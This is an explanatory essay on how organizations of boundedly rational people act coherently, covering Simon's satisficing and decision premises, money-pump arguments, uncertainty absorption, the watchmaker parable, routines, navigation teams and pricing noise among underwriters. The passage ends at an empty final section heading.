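# How organizations of boundedly rational people achieve coherent collective action

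## What does it mean for an organization to act coherently?

An organization is a group of people who divide up and coordinate work to do things that none of them could do alone. Examples include firms, hospitals, armies and government departments. Each member knows only part of what bears on a decision, has time to consider only some of that, and wants some things that colleagues do not. Yet organizations build aircraft, run hospitals and set millions of prices. Organization theorists study how they do it. The answer also matters to economists, because they usually model a firm as if it were one person with one objective.

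Much of the modern work on the question goes back to Herbert Simon, a social scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March. All three worked at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, so their approach is known as the Carnegie school. Their ideas about organizations build on a theory of how a single person chooses, but also partly oppose it.

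### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes the decision maker that economists of his day assumed. This "economic man" knows the relevant facts, has stable and well-organized preferences, and can calculate which available action best satisfies them. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in any choice of real complexity. He used the term "bounded rationality" for what they do instead, which is to make decisions with limited attention, memory, information and computing ability.

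A chess player cannot examine every possible line of play. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. A player can instead look for a move that leads to a clearly won position and play the first one found. When Simon tried this on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. Searching only until an option is good enough, instead of looking for the best, is called satisficing.

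Simon's other example is a man selling a house who decides to accept the first offer of at least $15,000. He might take $16,000 and miss a later offer of $25,000, because the offers may arrive one at a time and he must answer each before seeing the next. If he knew the probability of every future offer, he could calculate the best price to hold out for (Simon does the calculation in an appendix), but that requires almost complete information about the market. A seller without that information starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. The minimum he would accept at any moment is his aspiration level, which Simon expected to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are not.

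### Utility and coherence

The theory that Simon was arguing with has a precise form. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. When outcomes are uncertain, the person multiplies the utility of each one by its probability and adds up the results:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

An expected-utility maximizer always picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Assuming for simplicity that utility equals money, a bet with equal chances of losing €10 and winning €20 has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility drops to zero, so the maximizer prefers the first bet.

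A utility function can describe a person's preferences even if the person never thinks in numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out the standard result, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Such a function exists if the person's preferences meet four conditions. The person must be able to compare any two options. The preferences must be transitive, so that a person who prefers P to Q and Q to R also prefers P to R. No option may be infinitely better than another. And mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportions, must not reverse the preference between them.

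A weaker definition of coherence than this is enough for organization theory. Choices are coherent when they all fit one stable ranking of outcomes, and there are two classic ways they can fail to do so.

### Going round in circles

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a job candidate in a dean's office. She holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay. But she also prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She therefore pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now holds the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean could repeat the same trades. No ranking of the three contracts could produce these choices,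 because each contract would have to rank above itself.

A sensible candidate would foresee this and stop at C, because she knows that if she ever holds B she will pay to get back to A. Gustafsson accepts this and reorders the offers so that her foresight leads her to pay. The dean first offers to let her keep A for good if she pays $20 now. If she refuses, he will offer B in exchange for A, and if she refuses that too, he will offer C in exchange for A. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C over A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less $20, and she likes A enough to pay, although she could have kept it for free by refusing every offer.

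Writers disagree about how much arguments of this kind prove. Gustafsson uses them to defend the whole of expected utility theory, though for one of its conditions he claims only something close to a money pump. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against the general claim that anyone who fails to maximize expected utility must waste resources. The requirement that any two options be comparable looks weak, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality, and someone who cannot rank two jobs can decline to swap one for the other and lose nothing. Cyclic preferences are harder to defend, and they are enough to cause problems for an organization.

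### Paying two prices for the same thing

The other failure can happen without anyone scheming, and it is probably much more common in large organizations. Suppose a company spends money on safety at two plants. The last $1 million spent at plant A prevents 2 injuries a year, while the last $1 million at plant B prevents 5. If the next million at B would do about as well as the last one, moving $1 million from A to B would allow 2 more injuries a year at A but prevent 5 at B, so the company would have 3 fewer injuries a year for the same total spending.

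The two plants apply different exchange rates between saving money and preventing injuries. Plant A spends $500,000 to prevent one more injury and plant B spends $200,000, so the money that prevents one injury at A would prevent two and a half at B. Returns usually shrink as spending grows, so the gain from moving money from A to B shrinks as more is moved. Moving a second million dollars might lead to 3 more injuries at A and prevent 4 at B, which is still worth doing, but moving a third might lead to 4 more and prevent only 3, so the company should stop after two million.

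*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay on decision theory, applies the same reasoning to a hospital administrator who has $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. He can buy a liver transplant that saves one life for $1 million, a dialysis machine that saves three for $100,000, or hygiene training for nurses that saves an expected hundred for $10,000. If he could not have saved more lives by reallocating his money, then there is some price per life such that he bought every option below it and refused every option above it. More than one price may fit. If he bought every option below $500,000 per life and refused every option above $600,000, and there were none in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. A price can fit his choices even if he finds the idea of pricing a life repugnant and never thinks of a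 number. Very large items are an exception, since he cannot buy a $200 million programme however many lives it would save.

A difference in rates is not always a mistake. Injuries at plant A may be burns and those at plant B sprains, in which case the company is paying to prevent two different kinds of injury. But then it has to trade off burns against sprains at the same rate everywhere. The essay illustrates this with someone who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. One person making all three trades will probably notice the loss. If three departments of a firm make one trade each, each may have a decent reason for its own trade, and nobody notices the overall loss.

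### Testing for coherence from outside

An observer can test a decision maker for coherence from its choices alone, using revealed preference, a method the economist Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s. If someone takes X when Y was also available, the observer records X as ranked above Y. The observer then searches the record for a cycle, such as X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. At least one ranking fits all the recorded choices exactly when there is no cycle.

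Prices allow a sharper test of coherence. Suppose a classroom day of safety training costs $1,000 this year and an on-site day costs $2,000. A company buys 2 classroom days and 8 on-site days for $18,000. It could have bought 8 classroom days and 2 on-site days for $12,000 and had money left for more of both, so it evidently ranks the combination it bought above that one. Next year the prices are reversed, and the company buys 8 classroom days and 2 on-site days, again for $18,000, although last year's combination would now cost only $12,000. The two purchases rank each combination above the other, so no stable ranking explains both if the company wants more training of either kind.

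The test assumes stable preferences, but the company may have learned something or changed its mind between the two years. Preferences that differ between dates do not prove inconsistency at either. A short record of choices also passes easily because it has had few chances to fail. And an observer who describes outcomes finely enough can make any choices look consistent, for example by treating on-site training under last year's manager as a different good from on-site training under this year's. A more direct approach is to ask the decision maker for a coherent account of what they were doing, which is where Gilboa and Larry Samuelson (2022) start their theory of how people justify decisions. With an organization, it is not obvious whom to ask. Economists have run revealed-preference tests on real firms, and those results need separate discussion.

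### What coherence does not include

A coherent organization can still be ineffective. A company can rank its options with perfect consistency on the basis of a false belief about what customers want, and go bankrupt. Inconsistent choices can sometimes work better. In some biologists' models of foraging, an animal gets the most food by making non-transitive choices over time, because the options available now carry information about what will be available later. Perfect coherence also usually requires too much computation, so an organization that insisted on it might never reach a decision.

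Coherence is also distinct from agreement among members. The managers of plants A and B may agree on exactly how bad injuries are, but the company will still waste money if neither knows how much a million dollars would reduce injuries at the other's plant. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's team theory, a branch of economics, studies this situation, in which everyone has the same objective but information is costly to gather and pass on. Conversely, a firm whose managers disagree about everything can act coherently if one of them makes the final decisions.

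Coherence also does not make a goal good. The candidate in the dean's office could escape by settling on any of the six possible rankings of her three contracts, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another. A company that trades its workers' health for profit at a constant rate passes every test described so far.

Mistaking predictability for coherence is the subtlest of these confusions, because economists have often taken successful predictions as evidence that people maximize. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon used the economist Gary Becker's work to dispute this inference. Utility theory predicts that people will generally buy less of a good when its price rises, and they do. But Becker had shown that many other decision rules, some of them quite irrational, give the same result, because a higher price reduces what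 people can afford. If shoppers with $100 each spend a random part of it on a good priced at $10 a unit, they buy between 0 and 10 units, and 5 on average. At $20 a unit, the average falls to 2.5, though no shopper has maximized anything. The candidate with cyclic preferences is also highly predictable, and the dean makes money by exploiting that.

### The puzzle

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Cyert and March described "the problem of collective goals" this way: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." Simon had encountered the same difficulty in 1955. When a group decides, the payoff from each option is a list of numbers, one for each member, and such lists have no natural order. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to the engineers and 2 to the sales staff, and another is worth 4 and 7. Neither plan ranks higher until somebody decides how much weight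 to give each group.

So if a ranking of outcomes has to be somebody's ranking, it is unclear whose ranking a firm's choices are supposed to fit. The definition of coherence leaves a way out, since it concerns choices and makes no mention of what goes on in anyone's mind. A firm could pass the test without having a goal in the sense in which its members have goals. But then something other than a shared goal has to keep its choices in line, and coherent members are neither necessary for that nor enough. All four combinations can occur:

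| | The whole is coherent | The whole is incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| **Members are coherent** | A sole owner with a clear objective gives the orders, and competent staff carry them out. | Each plant manager spends a fixed safety budget as well as possible, but the last million prevents 2 injuries at one plant and 5 at the other. |
| **Members are incoherent** | Managers waver when they judge cases one by one, but a company rule funds every project that prevents an injury for less than $300,000. | Managers waver, no rule binds them, and the outcome depends on who came to the meeting. |

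The textbook economic firm belongs in the top left cell. The two cells on the other diagonal are more interesting, and Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, sorts the field's founders by them, though he discusses rationality in general and not only coherence. On his reading, Simon asked why organizations are more rational than their members and focused on limited minds, while March asked why they are less rational and focused on conflicting interests. Majority voting is the best-known example of the problem March studied, since it can produce a cycle even when every member ranks the options consistently. Gibbons thinks both effects occur, and that working out the net effect in any particular organization requires both men's ideas. If he had to keep only one question, he would keep March's, which he considers more useful for understanding real organizations.

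## How did Herbert Simon explain order among people who cannot optimize?

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon argued that people in an organization do not have to work out each decision from scratch, because colleagues and superiors have already supplied many of the facts, goals and rules they reason from. Each member solves a small problem that others have made simpler, and nobody optimizes for the organization as a whole.

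Management writers of the 1930s had offered general principles, such as that workers should specialize and that each should take orders from only one superior. In a 1946 article, *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon complained that such principles conflict and give a manager no basis for choosing between them. Suppose an accountant in a school department reports to a former teacher. If he takes orders only from her, the city's finance specialists cannot tell him how to keep the books. Letting them do so would give him two bosses. Simon proposed asking who makes which decisions and what influences each decision.

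### Decision premises

A decision premise is a fact, value or rule that a member takes as given when deciding. In *Herbert A. Simon*, a lecture note on the book, Simonsen (1994) quotes Simon's example of a park foreman who must choose among cutting grass, planting, maintaining roads and cleaning up. His value premises are the standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreation that the law and the public expect. His factual premises are budgets, work methods and unit costs. These premises make his problem manageable, and he never has to ask whether the city needs parks.

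In the 1997 commentary, Simon compared a decision to a manufactured product, assembled from parts that different people make. Before a company launches something new, engineers look for ways to lower its cost, marketing staff predict the size of the market, lawyers look for patent problems and finance staff work out how to pay for a factory. The executive who approves the launch combines their work.

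Simon preferred to explain behaviour by decision premises rather than by the sociologists' concept of a role, under which a captain goes down with his ship because that is what captains do. A role that is a fixed pattern of behaviour leaves the person playing it nothing to think about, but if it fixes only some of the premises, the person still has to work out what to do, so two people can play the same role differently.

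As quoted by Simonsen, Simon thought that people without cognitive limits would need only one rule of administration, to choose whatever best achieves their goals. Real people have limits, but how much those limits affect their decisions depends partly on where they work. So he thought administrators should design the workplace to bring members' decisions as close as possible to rational, judged by the organization's goals rather than the members' own.

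### How premises reach people

Dividing up the work already gives people premises for their decisions, because it tells them which questions they can leave to others. Simon was most interested in how decisions are divided between superiors and subordinates. If ten people build a boat and each follows a private plan, the boat will probably not be very seaworthy. They would do better if they all followed one design, even a mediocre one. In a car factory, the organization chart specifies who decides what, and the blueprint for the engine block specifies what the workers make.

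Simon took his account of authority largely from Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). A subordinate accepts authority when he lets a superior's decision guide him without examining its merits. Because this definition depends on the subordinate's behavior rather than anyone's title, authority can also run upwards. An executive who accepts his secretary's recommendation about file cabinets without checking it has accepted her authority. Simon called the range of orders someone will follow in this way their zone of acceptance. A clerk will file invoices in whatever order the manager likes but may refuse to forge one. Pay and the threat of dismissal widen the zone, but Simon thought habit, leadership and a shared purpose matter at least as much.

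An employee can accept orders without caring about the organization's purpose. In Simon's example of a shoe factory, the owner wants profit, the workers want wages and the customers want shoes. Making shoes serves all of them, so Simon called it indirectly a personal objective of everyone involved, and saw no need to imagine a group mind that holds it. This partly answers Cyert and March's point that only people have goals. It explains why the factory makes shoes, but it does not settle how much to spend on safety, which the owner and the workers may disagree about.

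Communication has to carry the premises of decisions in every direction, since the people doing the work are often the only ones who can see the relevant facts in time. It often fails, and Simon remarked that a very large share of head-office bulletins are never acted on. By 1997 he thought that time to attend to information had become the scarce resource, rather than information itself, so a good communication system has to keep most messages away from most people.

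Training gives people premises for their decisions in advance. These can be facts, ready-made solutions, a way of looking at problems, or values. Training is useful when the same elements come up in many decisions, and it can replace some supervision.

Simon's other main channel was identification, which means judging options by their consequences for a group one belongs to. A health officer who identifies with her department can concentrate on disease without weighing it against every other human value. Simon imagined a fire chief who did that weighing, decided that parks were more important than fire trucks, and turned his fire department into a recreation department. Nobody could hold him accountable, because he would be choosing his own goals.

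### One decision at a house fire

A firefighter at the door of a burning house has to decide whether to go up the stairs. Years ago, the city council decided that saving lives comes before saving property. The fire chief chose where to put the nearest station and what equipment to buy. Tonight, a dispatcher sent this crew and told them over the radio that a child may be upstairs. The captain has ordered the firefighter to take a hose up while a colleague opens the roof. She knows from her training what the colour of the smoke means and how a floor behaves before it gives way, and her loyalty to the crew makes her unwilling to leave a colleague without water.

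She is left to decide whether these stairs will hold for the next minute. That is hard to judge, but a person can do it, and only she can see the stairs. If they are visibly collapsing, the captain's order probably falls outside her zone of acceptance and she will refuse it. Simon stressed that firefighters, not chiefs, put out fires. The chief contributes only by influencing what the firefighters decide.

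### Means, ends and the missing exchange rates

The same people are also linked by a chain of goals. The firefighter climbs the stairs to get water onto the fire, the crew puts out the fire to save anyone inside, and the department puts out fires to reduce deaths and losses in the city. Each step is a means to the one above it and a goal for the one below. The sociologist Richard Scott, in a passage in TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, described an organization's hierarchy as a "congealed" set of such chains that promotes consistency.

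Simon warned that no real organization has a fully connected hierarchy of goals. A recreation department may want to improve children's health, give them something good to do and prevent delinquency, without ever ranking these goals. But he argued that its decisions combine them anyway. If most of the programme is athletics for teenage boys, the department has in practice given that activity a large weight, whatever the administrator had in mind.

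This seems too optimistic. An administrator's plan may reveal one set of weights, but another administrator in the same department can reveal a different set, as the managers of plants A and B did. Simon's other general premise, that members should be efficient, does not solve the problem. Efficiency means getting as much as possible for a given cost, and Simon conceded that this leaves open how to compare different values. A means-ends hierarchy can therefore direct everyone's work towards the organization's goals without giving them shared weights for those goals.

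### Programs and absorbed uncertainty

March and Simon developed the theory further in *Organizations* (1958). They observed that members often hardly search for options, because a familiar signal triggers a set of responses, which they called a performance program. When the alarm sounds at a fire station, the crew dresses, boards the truck and leaves without discussing whether to go. Later research on routines took up this idea.

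Purchasing offices also run on programs. Suppose a factory expects to use 50 boxes of bolts a week and delivery takes four weeks. The clerk's rule is to reorder when the stock falls to 200 boxes, just enough to last until the delivery arrives. He may still choose the supplier, so a program can leave some discretion. Production managers can predict what he will do and plan around it without asking him.

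The 50 in this rule may have come from three salespeople who talked to customers. The sales manager concluded from their impressions that the factory would need about 50 boxes a week, though he thought it could be 80. He reported 50 to his superiors, they put it in the annual plan, and the purchasing office took it as a fact. March and Simon called this uncertainty absorption, which occurs when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. If the factory turns out to need 80 boxes a week, the 200 boxes will last two and a half weeks and production will stop for a week and a half, although the clerk followed his program.

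People further up can judge whether they trust the sales manager, but they cannot easily judge his reasoning. That gives him a lot of influence over decisions he has no formal authority to make. But organizations need uncertainty absorption, because nobody at the top has time to read every salesperson's notes. An official forecast also keeps departments consistent. If purchasing plans for 80 boxes a week and production plans for 30, the company will waste money even if one of them is right.

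### The two watchmakers

Supplying premises would be hopeless if every decision in a large organization depended on every other one. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, argued that complex systems are rarely like this, and used a parable to explain why. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches with 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 + 10 + 1), but when a customer calls, he loses only his work on the current one.

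Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either of them adds a part. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. He multiplied three ratios:

- Tempus has to complete 1 assembly for every 111 that Hora completes.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and costs Hora about 5, a ratio of 20.
- Tempus completes an attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million, while Hora completes one with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine in ten. The ratio is about 20,000.

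This gives 20 × 20,000 / 111, which is about 3,600, or nearly 3,800 without the intermediate rounding.

The exact answer is only about half as large. Let q be the chance of adding a part without interruption, and let Eₙ be the average number of steps it takes to complete an assembly of n parts, counting interrupted steps and restarts. To finish n parts, a watchmaker first has to finish n − 1 and then take one more step, and with probability 1 − q an interruption at that step sends him back to the beginning. So

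Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − q)Eₙ

and, starting from E₀ = 0, the solution is

Eₙ = (q⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − q)

With q = 0.99, Hora needs 10.57 steps per assembly, and so about 1,174 per watch. Tempus needs about 2.3 million per watch, roughly 1,974 times as many. If each step takes a minute, Hora finishes a watch in less than 20 hours, while Tempus needs more than four years of nonstop work.

The discrepancy comes from the 5 in Simon's second ratio. Hora loses about five parts' worth of work when the phone rings, but nine in ten of his attempts succeed, and each of those takes ten steps, so his average attempt takes 9.56 steps. Replacing 5 with 9.56 reduces the overall ratio from nearly 3,800 to 1,974.

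Simon's point still holds after the correction, but only if there are interruptions. If the phone never rang, Hora would be slower, because his design takes 1,110 steps and Tempus's takes 1,000. Hora's design is faster when the chance of an interruption is above roughly 1 in 5,000 per part.

An organization made of fairly self-contained departments has a similar advantage. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each subsystem interact strongly while the subsystems interact only weakly. His example was a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. After a few hours, the cubicles in any one room are about equally warm, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building has nearly the same temperature. Someone studying one room can ignore the others in the short run, and someone studying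 the whole building over the longer run needs only one thermometer per room. Simon thought departmental boundaries work much like the walls. Employees deal mostly with a few colleagues, so a manager can ignore most of what happens elsewhere, and head office can rely on summaries.

The analogy fails for coherence. Heat flows between the rooms until their temperatures are equal, without anyone comparing them. But for money to move from plant A to plant B, where it would prevent more injuries, someone has to notice the difference. Dividing the organization so that each manager can concentrate on one plant also makes that difference harder to see.

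### Loyal to the wrong group, or consistently wrong

Simon knew that identification makes this worse. People usually identify with their own unit more readily than with the whole organization, and he gave "Our Bureau needs more funds!" as a typical expression of loyalty. He thought that because of this loyalty, almost no department head could weigh the department's financial needs fairly against those of others, so he wanted a central budget office without such loyalties. He also thought the bias did more harm higher in the organization, where decisions affect more kinds of value.

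In 1958, DeWitt Dearborn and Simon tested whether a manager's department affects what he notices. They gave 23 executives from one company a long description of a steel firm and asked them what its most important problem was. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Simon's theory predicts this pattern, but the sample is tiny. The study also cannot show whether working in sales caused the difference or whether people who already think about sales choose that career.

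Wrong premises are a different problem, because an organization that shares them can still be coherent. If a fire department's map shows a hydrant that the water company removed last year, every crew sent to that street will drive to the same empty spot. If the crews relied on their own memories instead, some would go to the wrong place, but probably not all. Sharing a premise removes disagreement, along with the chance that one person's mistake will cancel out another's. Simon's boat builders are better off sharing a mediocre design, but not one that would make the boat leak. Uncertainty absorption makes such errors hard to find, since the people relying on a number have usually never seen the evidence behind it.

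### Habit, emotion and power

Michael Cohen's essay *Perspective—Administrative Behavior* (2007) credits Simon with laying the foundations for Cyert and March, but points out that he set aside habit and emotion, which pragmatist philosophers had emphasized before the war. Simon did give habit some role in *Administrative Behavior*. He counted a typist's reflex in hitting the right key as a choice, listed habit among the reasons people accept authority, and treated training partly as a way of forming habits of mind. His 1997 commentary adds that a role made of premises leaves room for a person's wants and emotions. But the theory does little to explain the effects of emotion, such as when a frightened crew will stop following orders they would accept if they were calmer.

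The objection about power is more serious. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations*, a 2019 essay, argues that Simon was too confident that decisions combining many people's contributions would be coherent. Simon had cited a case study of battleship design in which experts of every kind contributed without lines of authority getting in their way. The essay's counterexample is the British physicist Patrick Blackett, who wanted to use operations research against German submarines in the Second World War and had to fight interference from Frederick Lindemann. The essay suggests that real organizations are often rational locally but "rarely coherent over the whole organization".

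Single cases cannot show how often either outcome occurs. The essay also overstates its point when it says Simon's description of behaviour leaves out conflicts of interest altogether. In his first chapter, Simon discusses wrangling between bureaus and says organizations use the formal hierarchy largely to settle disputes. In 1997 he added that later work on power and politics fits naturally into his picture of an organization as a balance between what members contribute and what they get in return.

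But Simon's theory does not predict who wins when managers disagree. Suppose the sales manager wants a high forecast because it will bring him more staff, and the finance manager wants a low one because it will hold down spending. The theory identifies the channels through which each can try to get a number into the plan, and it explains why the purchasing clerk will then use whatever number he finds there, but not which number that will be. Cyert and March built their own theory around conflicts of this kind.

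## How do routines and standard procedures coordinate people who never see the whole?

When a sales manager and a finance manager want different forecasts, they can avoid a fight by using the method the firm used last year. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built a theory of the firm around such habits in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They used the word "routine" for almost anything a firm does regularly and predictably, from reordering bolts to setting a research budget. Organization theorists now usually use it more narrowly, for a repeated pattern of interdependent actions by several people. Some routines grow out of a standard operating procedure, a written or customary rule about what to do in a given situation, and others form without anyone writing anything down.

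### Memory and truce

Nelson and Winter argued that a firm remembers how to do things mainly by doing them. Files and manuals hold some of its knowledge, but most of it lies with members who know their own jobs and recognize the signals from colleagues that call for each action. A hospital that had done no heart transplants for five years would still have its manuals and perhaps most of its staff, but it probably could not safely resume transplants immediately.

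A routine can serve as a firm's memory even if nobody knows all of it. A new employee learns one part from the people who do the steps before and after it, whose actions also show her when to start. The drawback is that the firm may not find out what an employee knew until after she retires.

Nelson and Winter also thought of a routine as a truce. Suppose a firm has always forecast sales by adding 5% to last year's figure, while the sales manager would like to add 10% and the finance manager nothing. Either could challenge the method, but then the other might challenge something else, such as the size of the sales team. So both leave it alone, and the firm gets a forecast every year without anyone deciding that 5% is right. The idea of a truce fills part of the gap in Simon's theory, since it predicts that the number in the plan will usually come from the same method as last year's. It doesn't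 explain how the firm arrived at 5%. A truce can also make a bad routine hard to improve, because colleagues may take a small technical change as an attack.

### A routine on paper and in practice

In 2003, Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland distinguished the general idea of a routine, its ostensive aspect, from what particular people do on a particular day, its performative aspect. Everyone in a company may agree that hiring means advertising a job, interviewing candidates and making an offer. But one manager phones a candidate's old employer before the interview, and another never phones. If the early call works well, other managers copy it, and eventually people think of it as part of how the company hires. Feldman and Pentland therefore saw routines as a source of change as well as stability.

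A written handbook differs from both how people understand a routine and how they carry it out. Managers can all follow the same handbook while applying different standards, so a company that wants consistent decisions has to pay attention to what they do, which is harder to observe than whether they signed the handbook.

### Learning a routine with six cards

Researchers who watch real firms rarely see a routine form from the beginning. In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) had pairs of people develop one in a laboratory by playing a card game with the two, three and four of hearts and clubs. Each player holds one card, and the other four lie on the board, two of them face up. One of the face-up positions is called the target, and a hand ends when the two of hearts gets there.

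The players take turns swapping their own card for one on the board. One player can swap with the target only if the two cards match in colour, and the other only if they match in number. They cannot talk or see each other's card. They earn money as a pair, and earn more by using fewer moves and finishing more hands in the time allowed.

Suppose the four of clubs is in the target. The colour player holds the two of hearts but cannot use it, because the target is black. If he passes, his partner can swap in the four of hearts, and the colour player can then finish with the two of hearts. With other cards, the colour player might put the two of clubs in the target so that his partner can replace it with the two of hearts. Neither player could get from the four of clubs to the two of hearts alone, and each has to guess which route the other has in mind.

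There are 600 ways to deal the cards with the two of hearts outside the target, so players can hardly memorize a sequence of moves for each. Egidi (1994), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with 32 pairs and concluded that players instead remember a few personal if-then rules. For example, a player might pass whenever the target is black and they hold the two of hearts. When two players' rules fit together, the pair appears to follow a plan that nobody made.

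With practice, Cohen and Bacdayan's pairs became faster and more reliable. They repeated the same sequences of moves, sometimes when a different one would have been better. The researchers attributed this to procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, such as riding a bicycle. It works quickly and fades slowly, but people find it hard to put into words, and a situation that only looks familiar can trigger it.

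To test this, they had players swap roles and told them to put the two of clubs, instead of the two of hearts, in the target. A player who remembered the game as a set of facts could adjust by mentally exchanging the suits and the roles, but one who relied on practised moves would have to learn new ones. In *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action*, Cohen (2012) looked back on this and similar experiments and listed fast action, slow decay and "inappropriate firing" among the properties they had traced to procedural memory.

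The inference is indirect, because the game rewards speed, and a pair might stick to a decent strategy simply because finding a better one takes time. Wollersheim and Heimeriks, in *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities*, put 84 pairs through the same change of task. Some pairs' winnings fell much more than others', and some pairs earned more than before.

The evidence that early experience matters is clearer. In *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, Egidi and Narduzzo trained one group of players on deals that suited one strategy and a second group on deals that suited another. Both groups then played the same random deals, and each continued to favour the strategy it had learned first. Some players used only that strategy for the rest of the session, even on deals where it worked badly. Two departments with equally capable staff could differ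 in the same way just because they started with different cases.

### Fixing a ship's position

In the card game, both players know the goal and can see most of what happens. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied a team whose knowledge was more divided, on the bridge of a US Navy ship. One person usually navigates on the open sea, but near land the ship needs its position more often, so a team takes over.

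Two sailors stand outside, one on each side of the bridge, with telescopic sights mounted on compasses. A recorder inside tells them by phone when to take a reading. Each aims at a landmark, such as a lighthouse, and reads its direction off a scale. They report the direction as three digits, which the recorder writes in a log. The plotter sets that angle on a one-armed protractor and draws a line on the chart through the lighthouse. The ship must be somewhere on this line. A second landmark gives another line, and the ship is where the two cross. The plotter then works out where the ship will be a few minutes later and picks landmarks for the next round.

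The sailor who reads 119 off the scale doesn't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter doesn't need to see the lighthouse. The plotter is the first person to know the ship's position, but he does only the last part of the work, and even that takes little arithmetic. If the team fixes the position every three minutes, he can find the speed in knots by dividing the distance in yards by 100, because a ship making one knot covers about 100 yards in that time. A ship that has moved 1,200 yards is making about 12 knots.

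Two lines on a chart will usually cross somewhere even if one of them is wrong, so a ship's navigation team always takes a third bearing. Three good bearings form a small triangle, and a bad one makes it larger. If the lighthouse is two nautical miles away and the sailor reports 129 instead of 119, the line misses the ship by about 700 yards. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, observed teams on several ships and found that they made surprisingly many errors but caught virtually all of them before the results left the team. One reason is that sailors take bearings before they are promoted to plotting, though Seifert and Hutchins doubted that the navy had planned this. A plotter who receives an odd number can therefore often guess what went wrong.

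They also found that sailors who treat a bearing as three digits often fail to notice an absurd one, which they could have caught by thinking about directions. One person can avoid that problem by doing everything, and according to *The American Practical Navigator*, the US navigation manual, civilian navigators must often take and plot the bearings themselves. The work therefore doesn't strictly require a team, but a team can take several bearings at once and do it again a few minutes later.

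Hutchins also observed a navigation team whose usual procedure stopped working when the ship's main compass failed as it was entering harbour. The sailors outside could then measure directions only relative to the bow, so for every bearing someone had to add the ship's heading from a magnetic compass and two corrections. The team had no practised way of sharing this work. Its members added the numbers in different orders, and after a few dozen attempts they settled into an efficient division of labour that none of them had designed.

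### The same customer at two prices

A navigation team finds out within minutes if its lines don't meet, but an insurance company may never find out that two of its underwriters, who decide what to charge for a policy, would charge the same customer very different amounts. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test in which an insurance company wrote up realistic cases and had underwriters price the same ones independently. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between the two prices by their average. Executives expected a typical difference of around 10%. The median was 55%, roughly the difference between quotes of $10,000 and $17,600.

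This is the same inconsistency as with plants A and B, since one company puts two prices on the same risk. It can arise even if every underwriter is perfectly consistent, because one may always be strict and another may always worry about old wiring. The paper also suggests that some of the variation comes from the same person judging differently on different days, but the company would have a problem even without that.

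High and low quotes don't cancel out. If the right price for this customer is $13,800, the company loses the business if it quotes $17,600 and wins it at a premium $3,800 too low if it quotes $10,000.

Kahneman and his coauthors recommend structured judgement, in which people score separate parts of a case on a common scale before they form an overall opinion. Kahneman had tried this in the 1950s for the Israeli army, whose interviewers were using their general impressions of recruits to predict how well they would perform. He had the interviewers ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before moving to the next. The new scores predicted performance much better than the old impressions, though far from perfectly. The interviewers also closed their eyes at the end and gave an overall rating, which predicted performance about as well as the sum of the six scores.

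The army result is about accuracy rather than agreement, so it supports the advice to insurers only indirectly. A common scale should still make underwriters' quotes more alike, because it stops them from choosing which features count. But if the scale leaves out flood risk, they will all charge too little to insure houses near rivers.

### Does the checklist do the work?

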